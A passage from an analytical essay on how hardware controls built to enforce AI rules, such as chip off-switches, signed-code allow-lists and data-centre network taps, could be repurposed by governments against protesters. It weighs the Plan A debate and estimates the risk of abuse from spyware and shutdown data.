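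The networks had wider weaknesses. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* (November 2026) describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, warning that attackers could compromise American networks from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years. According to Constantin's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026), a bipartisan House report said in August 2026 that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, and tied these to the hack.

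### Real and suspected repurposing

| Case | Established | Unproven or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Henan health codes | Officials gave 1,317 bank customers red codes for non-medical reasons | Whether more senior officials knew |
| Shin Bet messages | The agency tracked and warned people near a protest | Whether court rulings forbade it |
| TraceTogether | Police obtained data for a murder case | Any use against protest |
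| AirDrop | Apple restricted a tool that protesters were using | Whether Beijing asked for it |
| ICEBlock | Apple removed the app after a government demand | Whether officers' safety was the real reason |
| Sanchar Saathi | India ordered installation and withdrew the order | Any plan to spy |
| Max | VK can secretly change the app for one account | Any use of this against a particular person |
| Athens | Intruders tapped politicians, activists and journalists | Who the intruders were |
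| Salt Typhoon | Hackers copied data about court-ordered requests | Whether interception systems let them in |

Henan is the only case where officials demonstrably took a tool with an unrelated, widely accepted purpose and used it to obstruct protesters. The other cases still matter, but they can't show how often this happens, because journalists and campaigners have little reason to write about tools that don't cause a scandal.

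Central data let authorities pick out individuals. Officials in Zhengzhou could match bank customers to health codes, and police in Singapore could ask for one suspect's records. Apple needed no such data to limit AirDrop, because it restricted every iPhone in China at once.

Device controls can be repurposed quickly when someone can change their rules remotely. Officials needed no new app to turn the health codes against depositors in June 2022, because the codes had already existed for more than two years. Apple changed AirDrop within weeks of the poster campaign and removed ICEBlock on the day of the demand. VK can alter Max for a single user at any time.

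The amount of notice varied more. Apple changed AirDrop without an announcement, India's order was confidential, and Max shows users nothing when its settings change. Henan's depositors got no explanation either, but they could see the red code, and the scheme collapsed within days. The tapping in Athens was invisible to its victims and went on for months.

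## What would AI enforcement add to the powers governments already have?

Governments have tracked phones, cut off networks and pressed companies to remove apps without AI enforcement. A government that can already do these things might gain little from controls inside chips. But those controls could also let it act faster, target particular people, or act without a company's help.

How much AI enforcement would add to governments' powers depends largely on where the controls are. Rules for data centres apply to a small number of large companies, while rules for personal devices apply to the machines people use to write, organise and talk to each other. Most arguments that AI enforcement would be a light burden concern data centres only.

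### What a captor would gain from each mechanism

The table lists what each of five mechanisms would add for a captor, meaning whoever has taken control of the system for political ends.

| Mechanism | Existing power it resembles | Added power in data centres | Added power over personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Tracking phones through mobile masts | Noticing when a company moves its chips | Recognising a machine by a key its owner can't change |
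| Licensed off-switch | Internet shutdowns; blocks on stolen phones | Stopping an AI service without entering the building | Disabling chosen people's machines, even offline |
| Signed-code allow-list | App store removals; website blocks | Choosing which AI models a company may run | Banning a messenger or VPN, wherever people get it |
| Workload reports | Orders to hand over records | A regular account of what a company trains | A record of which programs each person runs |
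| Network taps on AI services | Wiretaps; court orders for stored chats | Reading users' requests without asking the company | None on the device itself, though its owner's AI requests pass through the tap |

Location verification would be a poor way to follow a protester, because timed signals only place a chip somewhere within a region, while a mobile operator already knows which mast a phone is using. The secret key that signs a laptop's replies to those signals would be more useful to an authority. An owner can replace a SIM card or reinstall the operating system but can't change a key built into the chip, so the authority could recognise the laptop whenever it replied.

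A licensed off-switch would be much more powerful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how licences for AI chips could work. Each licence would carry the issuer's signature, a number higher than the last licence's, and the permanent identity of one chip. These details would stop an owner from copying or reusing a licence, but they would also let the issuer choose which machine to stop. To shut down all the machines in a district, the issuer would also need sales records or location checks showing which ones were there.

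How quickly an authority could disable laptops by refusing to renew their licences depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose laptops had 30-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly across the month. If an authority refused every renewal from the first day of a protest, about 23% of the laptops (7/30) would stop working within a week. With one-day licences, all of them would stop within a day. O'Gara and colleagues point out that smaller licences have both benefits and drawbacks for governance. A short licence leaves less time for a prohibited training run, but it also lets an incumbent government disable devices sooner.

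Governments can already raid a data centre or cut off its electricity, so the off-switch would mostly duplicate a power they have. Plan A, the proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, would eventually let either country halt the other's data-centre chips at any time. That power would be new, but the most obvious danger is that one government would use it against the other, not against protesters.

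Workload reports could also reveal much more about individuals if they came from personal devices rather than data centres. A data centre's report might cover how much computation a company used, which training methods it chose and how often it deployed a model, none of which reveals much about any individual. The same kind of report from a laptop could show that its owner had opened a VPN or an encrypted messenger. Officials in Xinjiang had to question people or search their phones to learn this.

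Even rules that apply only to AI chips could serve an incumbent's political interests. Vipra warns in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that such rules would make it easy for governments to shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies out of favour. Vipra compares this to facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. An incumbent could, for instance, threaten to switch off the data-centre chips of an AI company that refused to help with propaganda or whose owner funded the opposition.

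### A signed-code rule during a week of protest

In a hypothetical country, every new laptop can run only programs signed by an AI safety authority. The law requires the authority to refuse to sign any program that can train or run prohibited AI, and allows it to withdraw a signature for the same reason. Each laptop holds the authority's public key and downloads a list of withdrawn signatures every day. After two uneventful years, hundreds of thousands of people march against the government. They organise on an encrypted messenger and use a VPN to read blocked news sites.

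A government worried about cheating would have a reason to require a signature for every program, even though a rule that covered only AI models would be much less intrusive. A laptop cannot easily distinguish a training program from a game or a video editor, which also do a lot of arithmetic, and anyone determined to break the narrower rule would disguise the training program.

On Monday the interior minister asks the authority to block the messenger. The authority only has to add one entry to the list, because laptops check whether a signature is valid, not why it was withdrawn. The law is a bigger obstacle, since the messenger is not prohibited AI. But if the messenger includes an AI assistant, as some do, the authority could suspend it on the pretext of a safety review. A court might reject that pretext, though perhaps not before the protests were over.

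The authority would have a better excuse for blocking the VPN. People could use a VPN to hide the traffic of an AI training run split across many computers, so the authority could argue that the original rule already covers the VPN.

The authority could also block software by delaying its approval. If a volunteer writes a program that maps police roadblocks, it won't run on any of the new laptops until the authority signs it, and officials can say they have a backlog. They can delay a messaging app's next security update in the same way. A delay is harder to challenge in court than a ban because nobody has formally refused anything.

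By Wednesday the government wants to block the messenger only for the organisers, because the ban is annoying its own supporters. The rule doesn't allow this, because every laptop uses the same list. The authority would need new software that checks a separate list for each laptop, and records of who owns which laptop. If the laptops already had individual licences, it would need only the ownership records.

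The rule also doesn't let anyone read messages. The authority could sign a spying program, but someone would still have to get it onto the laptops by hacking them or through a new law requiring manufacturers to install it.

| What the government wants | If the rule covers every program | If the rule covers only AI models |
|---|---|---|
| To ban the messenger | A list entry and a legal excuse | New law and new software |
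| To ban the VPN | A list entry and a better excuse | New law and new software |
| To keep the roadblock map off laptops | Delay | New law and new software |
| To block the messenger for organisers only | New software and ownership records | New law, new software and ownership records |
| To read messages | New software and probably new law | New software and probably new law |

The answers also depend on who holds the signing keys. If Apple and Microsoft held them, the authority would need the companies' help, or a law making them install the authority's own key on every laptop. Apple removed ICEBlock on the day the US government demanded it, which suggests that help might come quickly. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips could reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries had agreed to it. This could block the new software and the new key. It wouldn't block Monday's ban,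 which changes only the list, unless changes to the list needed the same agreement.

People in Russia and Iran use VPNs to reach blocked messengers, but a VPN can't help if the laptop blocks the messenger from running. A signed-code rule would also stop programs that pass messages directly between nearby machines, where no network filter can detect them. Protesters could still open the messenger's website in a browser until the government blocked it, or use older laptops. The rule would therefore be weak at first and grow stronger as people replaced their laptops.

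### Is the added power large or small?

O'Gara and colleagues accept that a body monitoring AI chips could learn a lot about companies and the public, and might gain control over which AI activities take place. But they say the added effect of chip controls "is unclear", because authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship.

It is fair to say that AI enforcement on personal devices would add little to the Chinese government's powers, since China searched over a million phones in Urumqi without any special chips. It would add more in countries whose governments have fewer such tools. India's government could not get Apple and Google to preinstall a single app. If phones in India had already contained a compulsory control, the government might have needed only to change its settings.

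Democratic governments already have other ways to watch people. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) says that governments sometimes "launder" surveillance by buying commercially available information. The essay also cites research in which language models identified anonymous writers on a large scale. A government that can buy people's data and identify them with AI may learn little more from workload reports. But purchased data can't disable a laptop or stop it from opening a messaging app. The argument that governments already have these powers is therefore much stronger for surveillance than for off-switches and allow-lists.

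The Clipper chip is some evidence that officials value access built into hardware even when they have other powers. The US National Security Agency developed the chip for telephone equipment in the 1990s, with a backdoor that would let agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. American police could already tap phones, but the government still tried to introduce the chip, arguing that it would help stop terrorists. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses, and few companies adopted the chip.

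O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the riskiest hardware and exempt ordinary chips, perhaps including gaming cards. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023. They say many of the methods they describe would no longer be sufficient if consumer devices could train dangerous models. Their verdict of "unclear" therefore applies to a system that would leave nearly everyone's devices unmonitored.

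### Are chip rules like prescription drug rules?

The most detailed argument about added government power concerns Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan, which would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists the fear that controls on computing lead to authoritarian rule among the ten main criticisms. He replies that large problems often require real restrictions, and that restrictions are not the same as authoritarianism.

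Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped with Plan A, compares its registration and inspection rules for the chip industry to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must also show that their stock is secure. When a pharmacy sells one of these drugs to a patient, it records the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

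Alexander says drug controls annoy doctors and patients and contribute to shortages, but haven't created a surveillance state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from around the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to around the 95th. A chip expert he consulted guessed it would move from the 20th to the 95th. Regulatory annoyance is a poor measure of political power, because a rule that barely burdens a company can still give an official a way to silence someone.

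The comparison with Xanax describes registration and inspection well. It even favours Plan A on one point, because the drug database records individual patients and the chip rules would record companies. But Plan A's halt switch would keep working after the chips were sold, whereas the government can't deactivate pills that someone has already bought. Letting an inspector see a data centre's traffic is also very different from letting one count pills in a factory, because a data centre that runs an AI service handles private text typed by millions of people.

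Personal devices are closer to another of Alexander's examples. He notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock police raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. Police use such methods to find small, easily hidden things that individuals own, and a prohibited AI model on a home computer would be one. Plan A would avoid this kind of search. It would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but nobody would check computers for existing models.

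### Who could read AI traffic under Plan A?

Plan A would move nearly all AI computing into monitored data centres fitted with optical taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the taps would give governments the content of people's requests as readable text. In the future the plan describes, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read AI traffic could read its opponents' strategies.

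Plan A offers some protection through zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't store a user's requests or the model's replies. According to 1a3orn, the plan would set three worldwide limits on computing for AI services, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Type of retention | Worldwide limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Zero retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million |
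| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion |

If the world used all of this capacity, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of it. That sounds worse than it might be for ordinary users, because a conversation uses far less computing than an AI that works all day. Suppose one H100-equivalent produces 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. The consumer allowance would then produce

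100,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 trillion tokens a day,

or a little over 1,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people. That is enough for a short chat, but nowhere near enough for an AI that helps to run a newspaper or a political campaign. 1a3orn adds that only comparatively weak models would qualify. The activities that most interest an incumbent would therefore mostly fall outside the full guarantee.

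Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives. He expects them to leave advanced AI in the hands of fewer companies and countries, with the public able to see much less of what they do. He also said that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of zero retention and without the ban on open-weight models. If the plan doesn't need such a low limit on zero retention, it could drop much of the surveillance that 1a3orn objects to.

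Another commenter asked what would change, since the US government can in theory already monitor conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. Alexander makes a similar point about the companies. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI already promises eligible business and developer customers, though not ordinary ChatGPT users, that it won't keep their requests (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Alexander therefore goes too far when he says that people will escape this kind of monitoring only if someone adopts Plan A.

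Someone else in the same discussion gave the commenter the best answer. American authorities can make a company disclose stored conversations when they have good reason to suspect the conversations contain evidence of wrongdoing. An official who wanted to read a critic's conversations would have to lie to the company about the reason. With a tap on the hardware, the official might not have to ask anyone. The company would lose its chance to refuse or go to court, and a promise not to store requests would offer little protection if the tap had already copied them.

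It is uncertain how much a finished tap would reveal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that by Plan A's own assessment, many of the verification systems it needs do not exist yet. Engineers might build taps that confirm what a chip is doing without showing an inspector any text. Unless they do, 1a3orn is right that Plan A would add a serious power. That power would cover what people type into AI services, but would not by itself expose the files or messages on their phones.

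People could also try to move to a provider in another country. The commenter who doubted that much would change suggested that companies in different countries would compete to offer better privacy, and that European governments might check each other's systems. 1a3orn did not find a choice between European, Chinese and American regulators reassuring. Alexander notes that foreign companies generally comply if the US government tells them to block American users. An American dissident might therefore need a VPN to reach a more private service abroad.

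### Would Plan A's checks catch a government spying on its critics?

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, criticised Plan A for giving the state tools it could use for repression. He says Plan A's checks are designed to "detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

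Chinese inspectors could visit an American data centre to check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model, while an American official uses the network tap to read what an opposition senator has been asking an AI. The official may have broken American law, but the inspectors could correctly report that the United States is keeping to the limits on AI, because it has not trained a forbidden model.

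The team behind the plan replied that Krier underestimates the powers the American government already has. They say it can see what is happening in data centres if it wants to. The president can also take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, or use export controls to stop a company from releasing its models and so destroy its revenue.

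These powers are real, but as one reader pointed out, a president who tried to exercise them would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. This protects critics, because an official has to decide whether spying on one person is worth a public fight with a large company. A tap already running for another purpose would remove most of this deterrent. In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors accepted that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

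The authors also argue that Plan A would spread power. Companies would have to publish their research and the code that trains their models, so the public and foreign governments could see what only the company and perhaps the American government can see today. They say the government could now block a model's release and nobody outside would know whether the model was really more dangerous than its competitors. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035 the plan would produce about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

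Letting outsiders read the training code is a good answer to the fear that an incumbent will secretly control the most powerful AI. If the government pressed a company to train a model that favoured the ruling party, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing. They might still miss it, because most of the training data would stay in a database that people could not inspect directly. The training code also wouldn't show them whose requests an official had read. For that, they would need a trustworthy record of the official's own searches. Krier therefore has the better argument about surveillance of the people who use AI models, but not about secret control of the models.

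### How long could a ban leave personal devices alone?

Supporters of a full ban also argue that it would add little to state power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a ban on one line of research "a drop in the bucket" for governments that already regulate so much. The page notes that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism, and says a ban need be no more invasive for the average person than controls on nuclear weapons technology if the world acts now. If the world waits, it says, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in perhaps ten years.

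Alexander describes a similar deadline in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once researchers could train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, he writes, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few machines. Some easy measures could slow progress in chips and training methods, but stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. Plan A is to finish the work on AI safety before then.

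Alexander says that even if consumer devices became a concern, Plan A wouldn't require licences for laptops and would fall back on taxes or redesigned chips. Neither would let an official single out a protester's laptop. But a redesign wouldn't affect computers people already owned, and it might not stop new ones from running a dangerous model that had been leaked. A government determined to prevent that would have a reason to ask for an allow-list. The comparison with nuclear weapons would then no longer apply, because almost nobody keeps enriched uranium at home and billions of people own a phone or a computer.

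## How likely is capture by a government in office?

No country has put AI controls on personal devices, so nobody can count how often governments use them against their opponents. The nearest substitutes are counts of governments that bought spyware or shut down the internet, and estimates of how often democracies collapse. These allow a rough calculation. Several of its inputs are guesses, but readers can change them and see how much the result changes.

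### How many spyware buyers misused it?

The European Union is a fairly demanding test of whether governments misuse surveillance tools, because most of its 27 members have independent courts and a free press. The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) reports on an inquiry that began in March 2022. The investigators assumed that every EU state had bought at least one commercial spyware product, and learned that NSO alone had sold to 22 agencies in at least 14 of them. They found illegitimate use in at least four countries (Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain) and suspected it in Cyprus.

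Four of the EU's 27 members is 15%. The Greek scandal involved Predator, so for Pegasus alone the figure is three out of at least 14, or at most about 21%. According to CEPA's *Pegasus surveillance plagues democratic Europe*, Israeli officials said they had licensed exports to more than half of the EU's members and had suspended two governments for misuse.

The widest count is in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. It lists 74 governments that obtained spyware or phone-cracking tools between 2011 and 2023. Feldstein and Kot class 44 of them as autocracies and 30 as democracies, and conclude that autocracies are much more likely to buy such tools. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on democracy, counted 88 autocracies and 91 democracies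 in 2023. On those figures, about half of autocracies and a third of democracies obtained the tools.

Feldstein and Kot also describe each government's known use of the tools in a line or two. Twelve of the 30 democracies reportedly used them on journalists, activists or politicians. The number rises to 14 if we include Ghana, where the evidence is only suggestive, and Indonesia, where the targets were religious and sexual minorities. Feldstein and Kot clearly describe political targeting by 23 of the autocracies, and possibly by about seven more.

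| Group | Governments with reported abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU states, any commercial spyware | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| EU states, Pegasus only | 3 of at least 14 | About 21% |
| EU states whose licences Israel suspended | 2 of at least 14 | About 14% |
| Democracies in the Carnegie inventory | 12 to 14 of 30 | 40–47% |
| Autocracies in the Carnegie inventory | 23 to 30 of 44 | 52–68% |

### Why the true rate could be higher or lower

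These shares are too low because some abuse stays hidden. In 2023 the inventory's entry for Serbia recorded only its intelligence agency's links to FinFisher, an older spyware product. By 2026, researchers had found spyware on the phones of Serbian students and a university rector. The entry for China mentions an app that police made visitors install and the widespread use of phone-cracking tools, so China counts as a doubtful case, although the evidence from Xinjiang leaves little doubt about abuse. More abuse probably stays hidden in autocracies than in democracies, because few local journalists are free to investigate.

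Other errors make the shares too high. A government often enters the inventory because someone found its spyware on a journalist's phone, while one that used the same product only on drug traffickers might never appear. Feldstein and Kot add that reporters have concentrated on three famous companies and may have overlooked the customers of others. Official inquiries also miss buyers at first. Agence Europe's *Pegasus spyware was sold to 14 Member States* reports that an NSO representative mentioned contracts with five EU countries in June 2022, and that the figure was 14 by the time members of the European Parliament returned from Israel a month later.

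Governments that buy spyware are probably more likely than average to spy on critics, because leaders who want to do so have a stronger reason to buy it. An AI ban with device controls, however, would give a surveillance tool to every government that joined, including those that never sought one.

This gives a rough range for democracies. If none of the countries outside the inventory would have misused such a tool, the rate is 12 out of 91, or 13%. If they would have behaved just like the buyers, it is as high as 47%. Spread evenly over the inventory's 13 years, those shares correspond to a yearly chance of 1.1% to 4.7%. Undetected abuse would raise both ends of the range.

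### How far shutdowns have spread

An off-switch in a chip is more like an internet shutdown than like spyware, and governments use shutdowns more freely than they use spyware. The number of countries with at least one shutdown rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to Access Now data reported by The Wire.

Some of that rise probably reflects better detection. Access Now's coalition began in 2016 with about 70 organisations and now has more than 366, so many more people are looking for shutdowns. The 52 also include countries whose governments did not impose one. The Central African Republic, for example, is on the list only because a shutdown in neighbouring Cameroon cut its connection.

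Counting only shutdowns with an openly political trigger is more useful here. Rosson and Anthonio found shutdowns linked to protests or political instability in 19 countries in 2025, and The Wire reports election shutdowns in eight countries. Some countries may be in both groups, so the total for that year is between 19 and 27. That is 10 to 14% of the world's roughly 195 countries, well above the yearly rate for spyware.

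The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the spyware range covers only democracies and many of the countries that shut down the internet are autocracies. Even so, the shutdown figure is a reason to doubt that governments would refrain from using an easy off-switch.

### A simple model of the risk

If a democracy has controls on its citizens' devices, its government could come to abuse them in two ways. The country might become an autocracy, and the new regime might use the controls on its opponents. Or an elected government might abuse them while democracy survives, as several governments have done with spyware.

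Let *h* be the chance that democracy breaks down in a given year, *q* the chance of abuse if it does, and *a* the yearly chance of abuse if it doesn't. The total chance of abuse in that year is

*p* = *hq* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

If *h* is 1%, *q* is 80% and *a* is 0.5%, then

*p* = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3% a year. The chance of avoiding abuse for *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That comes to about 32% over 30 years and 73% over 100.

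"Abuse" here means one deliberate use of the controls against political opponents. That could be a block on an opposition party's messaging app that a court lifts after a week, or the start of a dictatorship. Both count equally in the model, so its estimates are much higher than the chance of losing democracy for good.

The starting values for *q* and *a* are assumptions. The 80% chance of abuse after a breakdown is higher than the 52 to 68% in the Carnegie inventory, but that seems reasonable given how much autocracies hide. The 0.5% for surviving democracies is less than half the lowest rate for spyware. It might be right if people notice a blocked laptop more readily than a hacked phone, but it is the more optimistic of the two assumptions.

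### How often do democracies break down?

Some published evidence bears on *h*, but estimates for rich countries differ widely. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a model that predicts democratic breakdowns from a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours. The model's estimate of the yearly risk in the United States was less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Its estimate is 78 times higher for Germany in 1932, just before Hitler took power, and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972, the year before a military coup.

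Experts consulted by an American non-profit are much gloomier. Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* reports that they see a 19.2% chance of democratic breakdown in the United States within four years. If the risk is the same each year, that is

1 − (1 − 0.192)^(1/4) ≈ 5.2%.

V-Dem's yearly counts can be used to check the risk for the average democracy. The number of autocracies rose from 88 to 91 of 179 countries in 2024, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in 20 years*. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 92 by the end of 2025. Democracies therefore fell from 91 to 88 and then to 87, a net loss of 3.3% in 2024 and 1.1% in 2025.

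| Basis | Country or group | Yearly chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Historical model | United States, 2016 | Under 0.03% |
| Historical model | Germany, 1932 | About 2.6% |
| Historical model | Chile, 1972 | About 6.8% |
| V-Dem counts | All democracies, 2024 | 3.3% (net) |
| V-Dem counts | All democracies, 2025 | 1.1% (net) |
| Expert survey | United States, next four years | About 5.2% |

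The V-Dem figures are crude and cover only two years. They are net of countries that became democracies, so the true breakdown rate is probably somewhat higher. V-Dem also recalculates past scores in every edition, and one revised score can reclassify a borderline country. An *h* of about 2% seems reasonable for the average democracy.

The two estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than 150 and rest on different kinds of evidence. The historical model relies mostly on facts that change slowly, such as the country's wealth, the age of its democracy and its border with a democratic Canada, so its estimate would barely change if a president ignored Congress. By Nord and colleagues' measure, the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in over a century. They no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, although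 they say its elections remain stable for now.

The experts can see such changes, but they may read too much into them, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily picture, such as a coup or a stolen election. The historical evidence supports a more optimistic view. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy* on democratic breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure. Treisman (2023) argues in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that recent backsliding is not historically unusual, and attributes it to the lower incomes and young institutions of many newer democracies.

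Treisman and V-Dem differ more in tone than in substance. Treisman counts countries and finds that the share that are democracies is close to a record high. V-Dem's headline finding, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, is weighted by population, so India and the United States count far more than Denmark. When every country counts equally, V-Dem's score has fallen only 10% since its 2012 peak. Equal weighting suits this model better because *h* is the chance that any one democracy fails. But Treisman wrote before 2025, and the American figure has become harder to trust since then.

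### What happens when the numbers change

The table varies all three inputs. The first row uses the starting values above.

| Case | *h* | *q* | *a* | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1% | 80% | 0.5% | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| Rich, old democracy | 0.03% | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 41% |
| The same, with the lowest spyware rate | 0.03% | 80% | 1.1% | 11% | 29% | 68% |
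| Average democracy | 2% | 80% | 0.5% | 19% | 47% | 88% |
| The same, with *q* halved | 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| The same, with the highest spyware rate | 2% | 80% | 4.7% | 47% | 85% | Over 99% |
| United States, experts' estimate | 5.2% | 80% | 0.5% | 38% | 76% | 99% |
| Strong safeguards | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 26% |

Even in a democracy that is almost certain not to break down, the chance of abuse within 30 years is 15%, or 29% if elected governments misuse device controls as often as they seem to have misused spyware. Nearly all of that risk comes from *a*, so people who are confident that their country will stay a democracy have more reason to worry about ordinary elected officials under pressure than about a dictator.

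For the average democracy, most of the risk comes from breakdown, which is also where the design of the controls matters most. Halving *q* cuts the 30-year risk from 47% to 32%. A government can't do much to lower *h* by designing chips differently, but it might lower *q* by making the controls hard for a new regime to redirect.

Even to limit abuse to about a quarter of countries within a century, as in the last row, safeguards would have to prevent abuse in four out of five breakdowns and hold elected governments to one case in a thousand years. No comparable tool has a record close to those values.

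On this evidence, a reasonable guess is that a democracy with controls on every device faces a 15% to 50% risk of capture over 30 years. The lower end fits a rich country with strong courts, and the upper end fits a typical democracy. A guess above 50% requires accepting either the experts' view of the United States or the higher spyware rates, neither of which is absurd.

An international ban would put controls in many countries at once. With the starting values and 87 democracies, the model gives an average of slightly more than one new case of abuse a year. The chance of at least one new case somewhere in a given year would be about 68%.

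### Why a permanent ban runs more risk than a pause

Even a small yearly risk of abuse adds up, so how long the controls last matters as much as how strong they are. With the starting values, a ten-year pause gives a 12% chance of abuse and a hundred-year ban gives a 73% chance. The chance reaches 50% after about 53 years, or about 33 years for the average democracy in the table.

A pause also has less reason to cover personal devices. A ten-year pause might end before a home computer could train a dangerous model, in which case there would be no risk from device controls. A ban with no end date would eventually have to cover home computers, unless it also stopped the research that makes training cheaper.

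The advantage of a pause depends on someone removing the controls when it ends, as Singapore did when it shut down its contact-tracing system in 2024. But a government could declare the AI emergency over and keep the signing keys, perhaps to fight malware or child abuse, and the risk would then outlast the pause. The risk would also persist if each ten-year pause led to another.

### What a constant risk leaves out

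The calculation gives every country the same risk in every year, which is wrong in ways that pull the answer in both directions.

Countries differ in risk, which lowers the long-run figures. Suppose half of all countries have a yearly risk of 0.2% and half have 3.8%, for an average of 2%. If every country had the average risk, 87% would experience abuse within a century. With the mixture, almost all of the higher-risk half would but only 18% of the lower-risk half, for 58% overall. The table's 100-year column is therefore too high for a group of countries whose risks vary around those averages.

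Democracies also fail in clusters, because a depression, a war or a neighbour's coup can raise the risk in many of them at once, as happened between the world wars. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of cases, but governments may fail just when other countries are least able to object. If an AI ban relied on foreign partners to notice abuse, several of them could be in trouble at the same time.

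The model also assumes that each year is independent of the one before. A country whose democracy has just collapsed counts as a democracy again the next January, although in reality the new regime might stay for decades and have many more chances to abuse the controls. The model also leaves out the gradual spread of controls as people replace their devices, which would make the early years safer than the later ones.

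The most serious omission is that the controls might change *h*. If they help an incumbent find or silence opponents, they make breakdown more likely and harder to reverse. Most research on whether surveillance does this has focused on China.

### Does surveillance help governments stay in power?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

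The economists then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. They used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. Simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras would have been misleading, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually makes protest more likely led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

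This is good evidence that officials buy surveillance technology for political control, and moderately good evidence that it works. The purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. An area that bought many cameras may also have hired more police or detained more activists, and those measures could have kept people at home.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) examines how governments use information from digital surveillance. Chinese counties received new digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not. With the systems in place, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

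Xu argues that a government that can't tell who its opponents are has to keep the whole population reasonably content. Once it can identify the few people likely to organise a revolt, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The comparison is valid only if the counties would have changed in similar ways without the systems, and they may not have if the authorities sent the systems to restless places first. If Xu is right, reports of what runs on each person's laptop would be more dangerous than their contents suggest, because a government could start identifying its opponents from a list of people who use a certain messenger.

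Evidence on how long autocracies last is weaker. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, counts 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, of which 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived used significantly more digital repression on average. The paper also reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 since then.

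Digital tools don't fully explain why some dictatorships last longer than others. A rich and stable dictatorship can afford better surveillance, but it would probably outlast a poor one even without it. The tools also can't explain how a regime survived the decades before they existed. The link between digital tools and regime survival fits the Chinese findings, but it would look much the same if secure rulers were simply more likely to buy surveillance.

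Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, doubts that people in a new autocracy would be much safer if the police there lacked the skills to use such tools well. Chinese companies usually train the local security forces that buy their products, and Huawei engineers in Zambia helped officials break into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed to do it themselves. Weber also cites research showing that China's exports of AI surveillance go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which are more likely to buy during domestic unrest.

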